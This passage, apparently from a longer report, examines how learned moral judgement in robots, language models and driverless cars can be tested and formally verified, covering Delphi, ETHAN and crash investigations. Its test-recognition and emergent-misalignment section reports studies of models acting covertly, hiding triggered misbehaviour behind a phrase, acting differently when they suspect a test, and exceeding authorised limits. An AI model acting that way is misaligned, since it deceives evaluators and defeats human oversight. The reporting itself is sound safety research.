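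The argument succeeds against anyone who demands certainty, but it is less clear what matching people involves. The average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted ones, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead refers to careful and competent human drivers. Choosing a human standard is harder still in nursing, because no ward keeps a count of nurses' morally wrong decisions to compare with a robot's.

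The analogy seems strongest for licensing, since a driving test takes less than an hour, but examiners can rely on what they know about people in general, and checks continue after licensing. Nurses train under supervision, and regulators can restrict or remove their right to practise. Authorities could treat machines similarly, starting with a small supervised trial and allowing wider use as the record grows. This could work well for the care robot, because 300 supervised refusals already give a 1% limit. However, the robot's licence would have to name a software version and a type of ward, whereas a nurse keeps her licence when she learns something new, partly because we don't expect training to make her forget what she already knows.

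Liability works less well. A nurse who ignores a dangerous refusal may face a tribunal and lose her career, and both that prospect and her conscience affect how she behaves. A robot has no career to lose, but courts can make its manufacturer pay. This gives the manufacturer a strong reason to prevent failures that lead to claims, and the insurance figures suggest that Waymo has succeeded at this. The incentive is much weaker for wrongs that cause no measurable loss, such as needlessly overriding a patient's wishes.

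The analogy is weakest for errors that every copy shares. If 1,000 nurses each have a 1% chance of missing a certain kind of refusal on a given night, about ten will miss it, and their colleagues will probably catch some of those cases. Suppose 1,000 identical robots replace them, and the robots' software has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes them all miss it. The average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none of the robots fail and a 1% chance that they all do. Managers who planned for ten failures a night would be overwhelmed by 1,000. Because the average rates are the same in both cases, a machine that matches people on average may need to meet a stricter standard for shared faults.

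Shaw and colleagues' design could make this worse. Their machines learn from one another until they converge on a common way of deciding, and each one gives more weight to machines whose actions fit its current principles. Convergence doesn't ensure that their decisions are correct. Machines that start with the same mistake would give more weight to one another's examples and could reinforce it. Shaw and colleagues expect initial training on human behaviour to prevent this, but nobody has verified that training.

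Copying has a major advantage because one repair can reach every machine at once. CBT News reports that Waymo has had "a string of recent recalls", and when a fleet shares its software, the correction for a fault in one car can be applied to all of them. A hospital can't correct a mistake in all its nurses' practice that quickly. But an untested repair can spread a new fault to the whole fleet, so it makes sense to try each update on a few machines first.

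## How well does learned moral judgement hold up in tests?

Researchers have tested several kinds of machine that learned their ethics, from simulated household controllers to the language models behind chatbots. Many of the scores are good, but a bad answer can mean different things. If the care robot ignores a dangerous refusal of insulin, which nearly everyone would call an error, it is unreliable. If it reports a refusal but doesn't report the same refusal described in other words, it is unpredictable, whichever answer was right. If it consistently respects a clear-headed patient's refusal when half the nurses would have called a doctor, the result mainly reflects a moral disagreement. Unreliability and unpredictability are reasons to keep a machine out of critical use, while a disagreement is a reason for the hospital to decide what it wants the robot to do.

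### The ethical Turing test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people exchanging written messages with it can't tell it from a human. Allen, Varner and Zinser adapted the idea in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). In their moral Turing test, the conversation is about morality, and the machine passes if the questioners identify it no more often than chance. This test rewards machines that talk well, and a machine could fail it by being noticeably better than people. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore also considered a test in which a judge is shown what a human and a machine each did and asked which acted less morally. The machine passes if the judge doesn't pick it more often than the human.

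The version of the test that Charisi and colleagues discuss compares the machine's choices with an ethicist's. In a test of this kind, GenEth, a program that learns written rules from ethicists' verdicts, gave the same answer as the ethicists on most questions.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults pairs of moral evaluations, one by a person and one by the language model GPT-4, without saying which was which. The participants rated the model's evaluations higher on almost every measure. When then asked to guess the source, they did better than chance, possibly because the model's answers were better written. The model failed the imitation test but did well on the comparative one, which suggests that imitation is the wrong thing to measure.

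Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to testing moral judgement by imitation because such a test is open to deception and a machine can pass it with poor reasoning. They propose instead verifying systems that designers have made transparent, with the norms behind their decisions written explicitly. Most learned systems would fail that standard, however well they answered test questions. Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, and published a further reply in 2025 after a critical paper by Diane Proudfoot.

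Arnold and Scheutz are right that passing the test is weak evidence about cases outside it, for the same reason that passing a nursing exam is weaker evidence of a network's competence than of a nurse's. But comparing a machine's answers with ethicists' answers is still useful if the testers also measure how often ethicists agree with each other. If two ethicists agree on 85% of the dilemmas, a machine that agrees with one of them 85% of the time has done about as well as the other ethicist.

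### Delphi and its 1.7 million judgements

The best-known experiment in learned moral judgement is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. A user types in a situation, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi returns a verdict, such as "it's bad". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give the full account in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They took a Google language model with 11 billion weights that already had extra training in common-sense questions, and trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements from four existing collections. Most of the people who supplied the judgements were educated white Americans. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that people's shared moral principles could be found by collecting their verdicts on many cases.

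To measure accuracy, Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 1,000 situations it had not seen in training and had three crowdworkers judge each answer. By majority vote, the crowdworkers found 92.8% of the answers acceptable. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 79.5% without examples to guide it. The older GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with them.

The evaluators saw Delphi's answer and judged whether it was plausible, which is an easier test to pass than matching a verdict they had reached independently. Their own opinions probably affected their ratings too. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) found that people's reactions to an AI's moral verdict depend partly on whether it matches what they already believe. The 92.8% therefore measures agreement with American crowdworkers, which Jiang and colleagues set out to predict and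 Delphi predicted well.

Delphi also handled added context. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing a bear to save a child was okay, and killing a bear to please a child was wrong. The researchers wrote 259 such situations and compared Delphi's changes of verdict with people's. Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction as people's every time, and by a matching amount in 74.5% of cases. With 100 further training examples, Delphi detected hateful posts better than the best comparison model. These results are evidence that the network had done more than memorise its examples.

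Delphi's accuracy improved slowly with more training data. It reached 86.9% with 0.1% of the examples and 93.2% with all of them, so a thousandfold increase in data roughly halved the errors. If that pattern continued, which nobody has tested, cutting the error rate to 1% would take several hundred million times as much data. Some of the remaining errors may also be cases on which crowdworkers disagree, and more data wouldn't remove those.

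### Rewording and odd questions

Jiang and colleagues then checked whether Delphi affirmed human rights equally for everyone. They combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, which gave 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answer was wrong for 1.3% of them, or about 105. It made no mistakes on sentences about gender or sexual orientation, but it was wrong for about 6% of those that described people by economic position, such as poor or homeless.

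When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the error rate fell to 0.2%, or about 16 errors. This is partly because the first wording is ambiguous. Someone who denies that homeless people have a certain right may be describing how the world treats them. Most of the 105 original errors therefore look more like confusion between how things are and how they should be than settled prejudice, although a few remained under both wordings. This is only partly reassuring for a critical system, because a nurse typing a question won't know which wording leads to fewer errors.

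Other failures are harder to excuse. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi sometimes makes mistakes people rarely make, and they give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of the unusual queries it handles badly. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi also had difficulty judging unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry. It classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive. One would expect this kind of mistake about local custom from a model trained on American data.

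Some of the answers that visitors mocked are little evidence of how good the system's moral judgement is. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that the system rated spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents "okay" but spending $15 billion "wasteful". Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that it rated "becoming a robot" bad and "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. People could defend or attack these verdicts, and the second pair has no clear correct answer.

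*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects to the whole project of Delphi, which returns a moral prescription for any input. It argues that ethical inquiry is not "a test to be passed", a phrase it borrows from Mike Ananny. Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes people's judgements and isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. For critical systems, the more practical objection is that Delphi always answers. With the same training, it would be much safer if it could recognise unusual questions, such as the one about genocide and job creation, and return "don't know".

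Retraining Delphi on human-corrected answers to 78,131 questions from the public helped somewhat. Its error rate in the human-rights check fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, and from 0.2% to 0.1% when the test used "should" wording.

The other repair is a hybrid that splits a situation into parts, rephrases it, and gets Delphi's verdict on each version. It adds verdicts based on ten written principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then discards verdicts until the rest no longer contradict one another, and takes a majority vote. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult questions from the public and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones. People can also trace which verdicts led to the result.

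However, a single written rule cannot overrule Delphi in this hybrid, because the program gives Delphi's verdict on the whole situation three times the weight of a rule when it decides what to discard. The program also applies the rules by counting keywords in text that another trained network generates about the situation, so a missed keyword can leave "do not kill" without effect.

### Learning ethics from reward

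Delphi only gives verdicts, but Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) trained programs that act, in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*. In their simulation, 26 or 100 buildings share a limited supply of electricity, and a separate program controls each building. Every hour, each program receives 11 numbers, such as the time and the energy available, and chooses six, such as how much to consume, store or sell. The rewards encourage equal comfort among the buildings, low over-consumption, the building's own comfort, or a mixture of these.

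The researchers also changed the rewards partway through, to imitate a society whose morals change. In the harder version, only over-consumption mattered at first. Equality joined it after 2,000 steps, and comfort after 6,000. They ran their algorithm, QSOM, ten times on each task, along with a variant and two established methods that use neural networks, DDPG and MADDPG. These are the average scores, out of 1, for 26 buildings and a full year of changing energy needs:

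| What the programs had to learn | QSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal comfort | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Low over-consumption | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Goals that change twice | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

QSOM adapted well, and its results varied little between runs. With 100 buildings, its score on the changing goals fell only to 0.83. Chaput and colleagues acknowledge that the result is limited to one simulated neighbourhood. They had also tuned all the algorithms on the task in the last row.

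A larger limitation is that the score is the reward itself. It shows how well the programs pursued what the researchers wrote down, and leaves open whether that was ethical. A neighbourhood in which every home is equally cold gets a perfect score for equality. The individual rewards can look odd too. Each program's reward for equality is the neighbourhood's equality minus what it would be if that building were left out. Suppose two homes have a comfort of 0.8 and a third has 0.2. By the researchers' formula, each comfortable home receives about +0.08 and the cold one −0.22, so the penalty falls on the home that is going without. (The incentives still point the right way, since a comfortable home would earn more by using a little less.)

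QSOM can adapt because it keeps trying random actions. Reinforcement learners usually try fewer of these as they learn, but Chaput and colleagues turned off that reduction. Even an action with a poor record can still be chosen, and the program adds random noise to whichever action it selects. This is sensible for sharing electricity in a simulation, but a care robot that worked this way would occasionally try a different response when a patient refused a dose of insulin.

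This study is also hard to compare with others. Vishwanath and colleagues found that research teams rarely used the same test settings and generally compared their systems with ones that had no ethics. Chaput and colleagues made a better comparison, because the rival methods used the same rewards, but their result is evidence that their system learns better, not that its ethics are better.

### Are language models consistent?

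Language models are the largest current example of systems that learn norms. Some developers train them on both human ratings and preference labels that another model generates by applying principles written by people.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested several models in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They asked about the same dilemma in two ways, so that "yes" to one question meant the same as "no" to the other. Most models, unlike people, leaned towards "no" both times. In the care robot, such a model would answer "no" to "Should I report her refusal?" and "no" again to "Should I keep her refusal to myself?" The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The researchers traced these biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, the stage at which it learns its norms.

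A system whose moral judgement changes when a question is reversed is clearly unpredictable, because no moral theory makes the right action depend on which way round the question is asked. This is easy to test for. A hospital could ask the system every question both ways and call a nurse if the answers conflict.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen reached a more favourable result in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (2025). They asked seven models to judge more than 10,000 personal conflicts from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model's judgements were moderately to highly consistent when it was asked again, but agreement between models was much lower. Much of the apparent unreliability across models may therefore be stable moral disagreement, in which case a hospital could choose the model whose judgements it prefers.

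Models have also done well against an expert. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. American readers rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This is good evidence that its advice is persuasive and sensible in ordinary dilemmas. But the ratings only show how good the advice seemed to readers. The study didn't measure how often the model gave terrible advice, which matters more in a critical system than the average quality of its advice.

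### Robots and medical emergencies

Results are worse when a model's answer leads to physical action. Hundt and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asked models to judge whether commands to a robot were acceptable. Every model they tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. Several approved taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or a cane. There is no serious moral disagreement that this is wrong, so approving it counts as unreliable judgement. Newer models may do better.

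The quality of a model's medical advice can depend heavily on the person asking. In a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what to do. When the models were given the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group without them. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

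The models in that trial date from 2024, and medical knowledge isn't moral judgement. The result still matters for testing ethics because nearly all the tests above use short descriptions in which a researcher has included the relevant facts. A patient or a tired nurse may leave out the fact that the right decision depends on.

### Narrow training can have broad effects

Retraining can change how a network fails. In an extreme example, described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. Although the examples didn't deal with ethics in general, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including praise for enslaving humans. The original model never gave such answers to these questions.

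As a control, the researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but this time the user explained that the request was for a class on computer security. That copy showed almost none of the wider misbehaviour. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and what the network learned seems to depend on the apparent intention behind the code. In another version, the misbehaviour appeared only when the question contained a trigger phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

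This finding strongly supports the worry that nobody can foresee what a network will learn. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident. In a hospital, a small update about record-keeping could alter how a robot treats patients, and a test limited to record-keeping would miss the change.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified patterns inside the network that accompany the misbehaviour and could help detect it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's normal behaviour. Developers may therefore be able to detect and correct this kind of fault without understanding every weight, but only if they look for it.

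### When a model recognises the test

Relying on these scores means assuming that a machine behaves in a test as it would in use. This is reasonable for Delphi and QSOM, since neither can tell the two apart, but language models sometimes can. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

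Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to consult a written policy against covert actions, such as secretly distorting information its user needed (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and when the researchers suppressed such remarks, covert actions became more common. Some of the improvement is probably real, but some may last only as long as the model treats the situation as a possible test.

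Software can recognise a test without having learned to. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's engine software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Programmers had written that behaviour on purpose, and investigators could find it in the code. A trained network may behave the same way without containing any lines of code that specify the behaviour.

A machine's ability to recognise tests weakens good results more than bad ones. If a care robot handles 300 staged refusals correctly but can tell that they are staged, the resulting 1% upper limit on its failure rate applies only to staged refusals. A serious failure in a test is still a reason not to use the machine.

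According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. People with very different moral views can agree that a model should stay within those limits, so this was unreliability. Testing caught the problem before the public release, and the developers didn't need to read the network's weights to find it. If the model had passed, they would still have had to ask whether it had recognised the tests.

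## If only the perception is learned, what does a proof about the decisions still guarantee?

Designers who want both learning and proof in a critical system usually confine the learning to perception. Charisi and colleagues warned in 2017 that this doesn't remove the verification problem. Engineers can prove that such a machine never chooses an action that is forbidden in the situation it perceives. It can still choose a forbidden action when its perception is wrong, and a proof about the decisions can't establish how often that will happen.

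*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends the arrangement anyway, with symbolic components making the executive decisions so that engineers can check them. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017), reactive or adaptive components handle fast-changing surroundings and a "rational agent" makes the high-level choices, which puts the decisions and the responsibility for them in one place.

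### Checking beliefs instead of events

A rational agent in this sense is a program that stores explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a statement in its memory, such as "there is an obstacle ahead", and it may be false. A layer between the sensors and the agent turns measurements into statements. On a satellite, the control system might work with "thruster fuel pressure is 65.3" and the agent with "a thruster is broken". In a driverless car, a trained network would do much of this translation.

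*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) explains in detail a method for checking such agents that dates from 2013. The method starts with a list of every statement the agent could receive from outside. Whenever the agent requests information, a model checker tries every combination of those statements, so the result holds whatever the sensors report, true or false. The checker runs the agent's actual program instead of a simplified model of it.

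Dennis gives a small example in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*. A robot has two rules: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow a path if it believes there is one. This gives four possible combinations of beliefs. The one most worth checking is when the robot believes there is both an obstacle and a path, because if the second rule took priority, the robot would walk into obstacles.

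The property being checked also changes. An ordinary safety requirement is □¬bad, which means that nothing bad will ever happen. For the agent, the researchers check □B¬bad, where B stands for "the agent believes". They paraphrase this as the agent never believing that something bad happens. Fisher said in a workshop talk that they verify "not what system does, but what it tries to do".

The formula and the paraphrase aren't quite equivalent. Taken literally, the formula requires the agent to believe that nothing bad is happening. An agent with no belief either way, perhaps because its camera is off, satisfies only the paraphrase. The difference is smaller in practice because these agent programs use a closed-world assumption, treating anything they don't believe as false. One of the aircraft programs described below concludes that all is well unless it believes the brakes have failed, so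 it would still conclude this if its brake sensor stopped working without warning.

Dennis and colleagues have a good reason to prove only that the agent decides correctly given its beliefs. A proof about real events needs a model of the real world, and the assumptions in such a model are easy to hide from users. Dennis and colleagues also want to know whether the agent decides as a human operator would with the same information. We judge people partly in this way. A driver who hits somebody she couldn't have seen isn't reckless, though she may be negligent if she never cleaned her windscreen. The proof covers how the agent acts on its beliefs, but not whether its perception is good enough to make those beliefs accurate.

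### From beliefs back to facts

Dennis and colleagues show how to recover a claim about the world, using the example of a robot that searches a collapsed building, modelled as a grid of nine squares. They proved that if the robot decides it can leave, then it believes either that it has found the trapped person or that the area is empty. They also proved that if the robot never believes it sees anybody, it eventually believes it has visited every square.

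To conclude that the robot will really find the person, they had to assume three things:

- The robot believes it sees the person exactly when they are in the same square.
- It believes it has reached a square exactly when it has.
- The person doesn't move.

The stronger result then follows logically. The proof fails without the last assumption, because someone who crawls from an unsearched square to a searched one may never be found.

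This guarantee is conditional, but it states its conditions explicitly, so a rescue team can dispute them. That is an advantage over a simulation that leaves the same assumptions unstated. But learned perception breaks the first condition, because "exactly when" allows no missed person and no false alarm, and no camera network achieves that. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to a robot with error-free perception, which nobody can build.

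The list of conditions also grows with the number of parts. When Dennis and colleagues added a second robot to lift the rubble, they could check each robot's program separately, which kept the verification searches small. To combine the two results, they had to assume that every message from the searcher arrives.

Even accurate perception wouldn't always be enough. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, modelled a robot that intercepts people walking towards a hole. They couldn't prove that nobody falls in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. They did prove the narrower property that if the robot believes a person is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that this person has fallen. They then used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate the probability of a fall.

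An earlier experiment used small physical robots, some of them standing in for humans, and tracked them with a motion-capture system. When two "humans" were in danger, the rescuing robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Some of the failures came from noise and from starting positions that left the robot too little time to reach both.

### ETHAN and the unmanned aircraft

The same group applied the method to ethics with ETHAN, a language for programming agents that control unmanned aircraft. They published a prototype in 2013 and a fuller study in 2016. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes the prototype. Its agent normally follows plans that engineers are assumed to have checked against the Rules of the Air. It considers ethics only when no plan applies, or when the aircraft has tried a plan and it isn't working. The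 agent then requests new plans from a separate planner, which lists the ethical concerns each one might violate, and the agent chooses a plan.

An ethical policy ranks the concerns. The general version puts harm to people first, then harm to animals, damage to the aircraft itself and damage to property. Designers replace these with concrete concerns for each phase of flight, because moving ten metres to the left may endanger people on the ground but not in the air. To choose between two plans, the agent sets aside the violations they share and compares the gravest remaining violation in each. It picks the plan whose gravest violation is less serious or, if they are equally serious, the plan with fewer violations. No concern is absolute, so the aircraft may violate any of them when every alternative is worse.

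The researchers worked out three emergencies with a former air force navigator and a private pilot. A higher number marks a more serious concern:

| Emergency | Options and the concerns each might violate | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail while lining up for take-off | Left, into the runway lights (1, 2); right, towards a member of staff (1, 3); straight on, towards a manned aircraft (4) | Left |
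| Another aircraft keeps coming head-on after the required right turn | Left, against the rules (2); emergency landing (2, 3, 4); return to base (4) | Left, then return to base when the intruder matches the turn |
| Fuel runs low with no safe landing site | Field with power lines (1, 2, 3, 4); field with people (2, 5); empty road (2, 4) | Road |

For the second emergency, the model checker let the intruder appear or vanish at any moment and let each plan succeed or fail. For each of the four concerns, the researchers proved that if the chosen plan violates it, every untried plan violates a concern at least as serious. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states. They called the work preliminary and left open how it would scale.

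The 2016 study added a different kind of check. Dennis and Fisher describe an emergency landing with four possible sites: a field with power lines, a field with people, an empty road and an empty field. The checker varied which sites were available and confirmed that the aircraft used the road only when no empty field was available. In a third kind of check, which Dennis lists in her slides, the plans were anonymous and the checker tried every combination of violated concerns. This check is the broadest because it doesn't depend on anyone having thought of the relevant emergency beforehand.

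All of these proofs take the ranking as given. The published listing for the brake failure numbers its four concerns in the opposite order from the text, with the manned aircraft lowest. This is probably a slip, since the aircraft correctly turned left, as described in the text. But an aircraft that used those numbers would drive straight at the manned aircraft while still choosing the least unethical plan by its own ranking. A scenario check with a stated right answer would catch the mistake.

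### Who says the road is empty?

ETHAN does not observe the ground itself. It gets its concerns from the planner, and in the prototype programmers had written the planner's answers for each emergency by hand. Dennis and Fisher noted in 2018 that case studies of such ethical reasoners either establish the facts in very simple ways or take them from an oracle, a source assumed to be right. For example, Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed an "ethical governor" to veto unlawful strikes by autonomous weapons, and their work assumes that the weapon can tell targets apart accurately "despite the fog of war". One of the open questions Dennis lists for the field is how to get the information needed to start ethical reasoning.

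In a real aircraft, a trained network might label the landing sites, and a verified policy for choosing among them could make the network's errors worse. Suppose ten fields are within reach, all with people in them, and the only other site has power lines. The policy would choose the power lines over a crowded field. But if the network labels any of the ten fields as empty, the agent will land among people, because that field looks like the best option. If the network makes this error 1% of the time for each field, independently of the others, the chance of landing among people is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

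So a 1% error in perception has become an error of nearly 10% in the decision, even though every property the researchers proved still holds. The agent looks for the site with the fewest apparent drawbacks, so it tends to choose sites where the network has missed a crowd. Designers could make the aircraft check the chosen site again before committing. If the second check were wrong 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, the chance of landing among people would drop to about 0.1%. But if the network missed the crowd because of low evening sun, it would probably miss it again.

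### One missed person in 10,000

A driverless car makes the arithmetic simpler. Suppose engineers have proved that it never drives at a person it believes is there. Its risk in each encounter with a pedestrian has two parts:

P(collision) = P(missed) × P(collision if missed) + P(seen) × P(collision if seen)

The proof concerns the second part. Suppose it reduces that part to zero, ignoring problems with brakes and icy roads. If perception misses one person in 10,000 encounters and half of the misses lead to a collision, the collision rate is 1/10,000 × 1/2, or 5 in 100,000. If the target is one in ten million, that rate is 500 times too high, even though the proof about the car's decisions holds.

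The proof is still worth having. If an unverified program also ignored one correctly reported person in 1,000, and half of those cases ended in a collision, the total would be about 55 in 100,000, and better cameras would hardly reduce it. Once engineers have removed that fault, they know the remaining risk comes from perception and can work on reducing it. To meet the target, perception would have to miss no more than one person in five million. By the zero-failure bound, engineers would need about 15 million encounters without a miss to show this with 95% confidence.

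The obvious remedy is to add a second sensor. Suppose it also misses one person in 10,000 and the car brakes if either sensor detects somebody. If the errors are independent, both sensors miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. Half of those misses cause a collision, so the rate is 5 collisions per billion encounters, one-twentieth of the target.

Now suppose that 1% of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as heavy rain. Both sensors then miss the same person about once in a million encounters, and the collision rate is about 5 in ten million. That is 100 times worse than with independent errors and five times worse than the target. The second sensor still cuts the collision rate by a factor of 100, but with independent errors it would have cut it by a factor of 10,000.

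The target allows shared failures to make up only about 0.19% of misses. To show this by observation, engineers would need to see nearly 1,600 misses by one sensor without the other missing the same person in any of them. At one miss in 10,000 encounters, that takes about 16 million encounters, slightly more than testing the whole system directly would take. Butler and Finelli's objection to backup programs therefore applies here too.

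A car that brakes when either sensor reports a person also brakes for false alarms from either one. Passengers dislike the needless braking and drivers behind may hit the car, so designers are tempted to make it wait until the detection is certain.

### Tempe, 2018

Uber gave in to that temptation. On 18 March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. It switched its label for her several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

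Those were errors of perception, but parts of the program that people had written made them fatal. Whenever the label changed, the program stopped using its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. The design didn't account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. When the program identified a bicycle in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited one second to respond because Uber had added a delay to deal with false alarms. It then slowed only gently, because the designers had ruled out emergency braking when it could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

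(The Board gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.)

Whether a proof about the decisions would have helped depends on the wording of the property proved. The car satisfied "Never drive at a pedestrian you believe is there", because it never believed a pedestrian was there. It did not satisfy "Brake as soon as you believe anything is in your path", and a model checker would have found the one-second delay. But Uber had added that delay deliberately and might well have written it into the specification.

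Model checking might have helped more with the changing labels. A checker that tries every sequence of reports would try one in which an object's label changes from vehicle to bicycle and back within a few seconds, a sequence a human tester might never think of. But somebody would still have had to require that the car respond to an object moving into its path, whatever its label.

### San Francisco, 2023

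On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and the collision threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report (2024) includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The taxi had classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond to side impacts by leaving the traffic lane. A side camera still showed the woman's feet and lower legs, but the software neither classified them correctly nor tracked them.

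Here the main fault was in the beliefs, and the program acted on them as its designers intended. Nothing in the findings suggests that the taxi broke the rule "never move while you believe somebody is under the car". A stricter rule, "move only if you believe that nobody is under the car", could have kept it still, but only if the program didn't infer that nobody was there from having seen nobody, an inference that the closed-world assumption would allow. The two rules differ in the same way as the paraphrase and the literal formula.

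Exponent observed that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without finding out more. Before the report came out, Cruise had recalled the software in 950 cars, in November 2023, and changed it so that the cars would stay where they were after similar collisions. A better rule can therefore make up for poor perception if designers have a safe action to fall back on, such as keeping a stationary car where it is. They have no such action for an aircraft that is running out of fuel.

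### School buses, 2025

A more recent case is harder to classify as a fault of perception or of rules. In October 2025 American regulators opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around it, passing its extended stop arm. Waymo said the flashing lights and stop sign had not been visible from the car's position. If so, the car's sensors could not have detected them, but its designers could have programmed it to treat any stopped school bus as if its lights were flashing until it could see that they were not.

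Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025. By then, the Austin school district had reported further violations, some of them after the company had updated its cars. The repeated failures suggest that the fault was not limited to one bad viewing angle, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of it was faulty perception and how much was a bad decision rule.

If a verified decision-maker logged its beliefs, investigators could sort such cases more easily by checking what the car believed when it pulled out. They would examine the perception if the car believed the lights were off, and the rule if it had no belief about the lights.

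### Contracts for perception

The rescue robot's proof assumed perfect sensors, but many proofs need only a weaker assumption. An assume-guarantee contract states what one component must deliver and what the next component guarantees if it does. If perception satisfies an assumption A, and the decision-maker guarantees G whenever A holds, then together they guarantee G.

Suppose a car needs 10 metres to stop and brakes as soon as its estimate of the distance to a pedestrian falls to 13 metres. The contract could be that the estimate is never more than 3 metres too long. Then, when the pedestrian is 10 metres away, the estimate is at most 13 metres, so the car has begun to brake. The proof takes one line and doesn't involve pixels. The contract also replaces "correct perception" with a number engineers can measure.

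Engineers still have to show that the perception system satisfies its contract. They can't prove this for all real photographs, for the same reason that they can't define a hidden tablet in pixels. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023), Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues construct contracts from a finite set of images for a lane-keeping car and a farm robot that follows crop rows. They prove that the controller keeps the vehicle safe if perception errors stay within the contract, but they rely on testing for evidence that the network's errors do so on new images.

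If the perception contract has only been tested, the proof about the decisions gives a statistical guarantee. Suppose that in 3,000 test encounters, no estimate is more than 3 metres too long. Engineers can then be 95% confident that at most one encounter in 1,000 breaks the contract. With the proof, the same bound, no lower, applies to how often the car stops too late, assuming that its brakes work and that the tests resemble real streets.

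### Aircraft on the taxiway

Researchers have studied how learned perception and a written controller work together most closely in TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing. A camera on an aircraft photographs the ground ahead. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle at which it is pointing, and a simple controller uses these estimates to steer it back to the line. The system suits this research because both estimates are numbers that a simulator can check.

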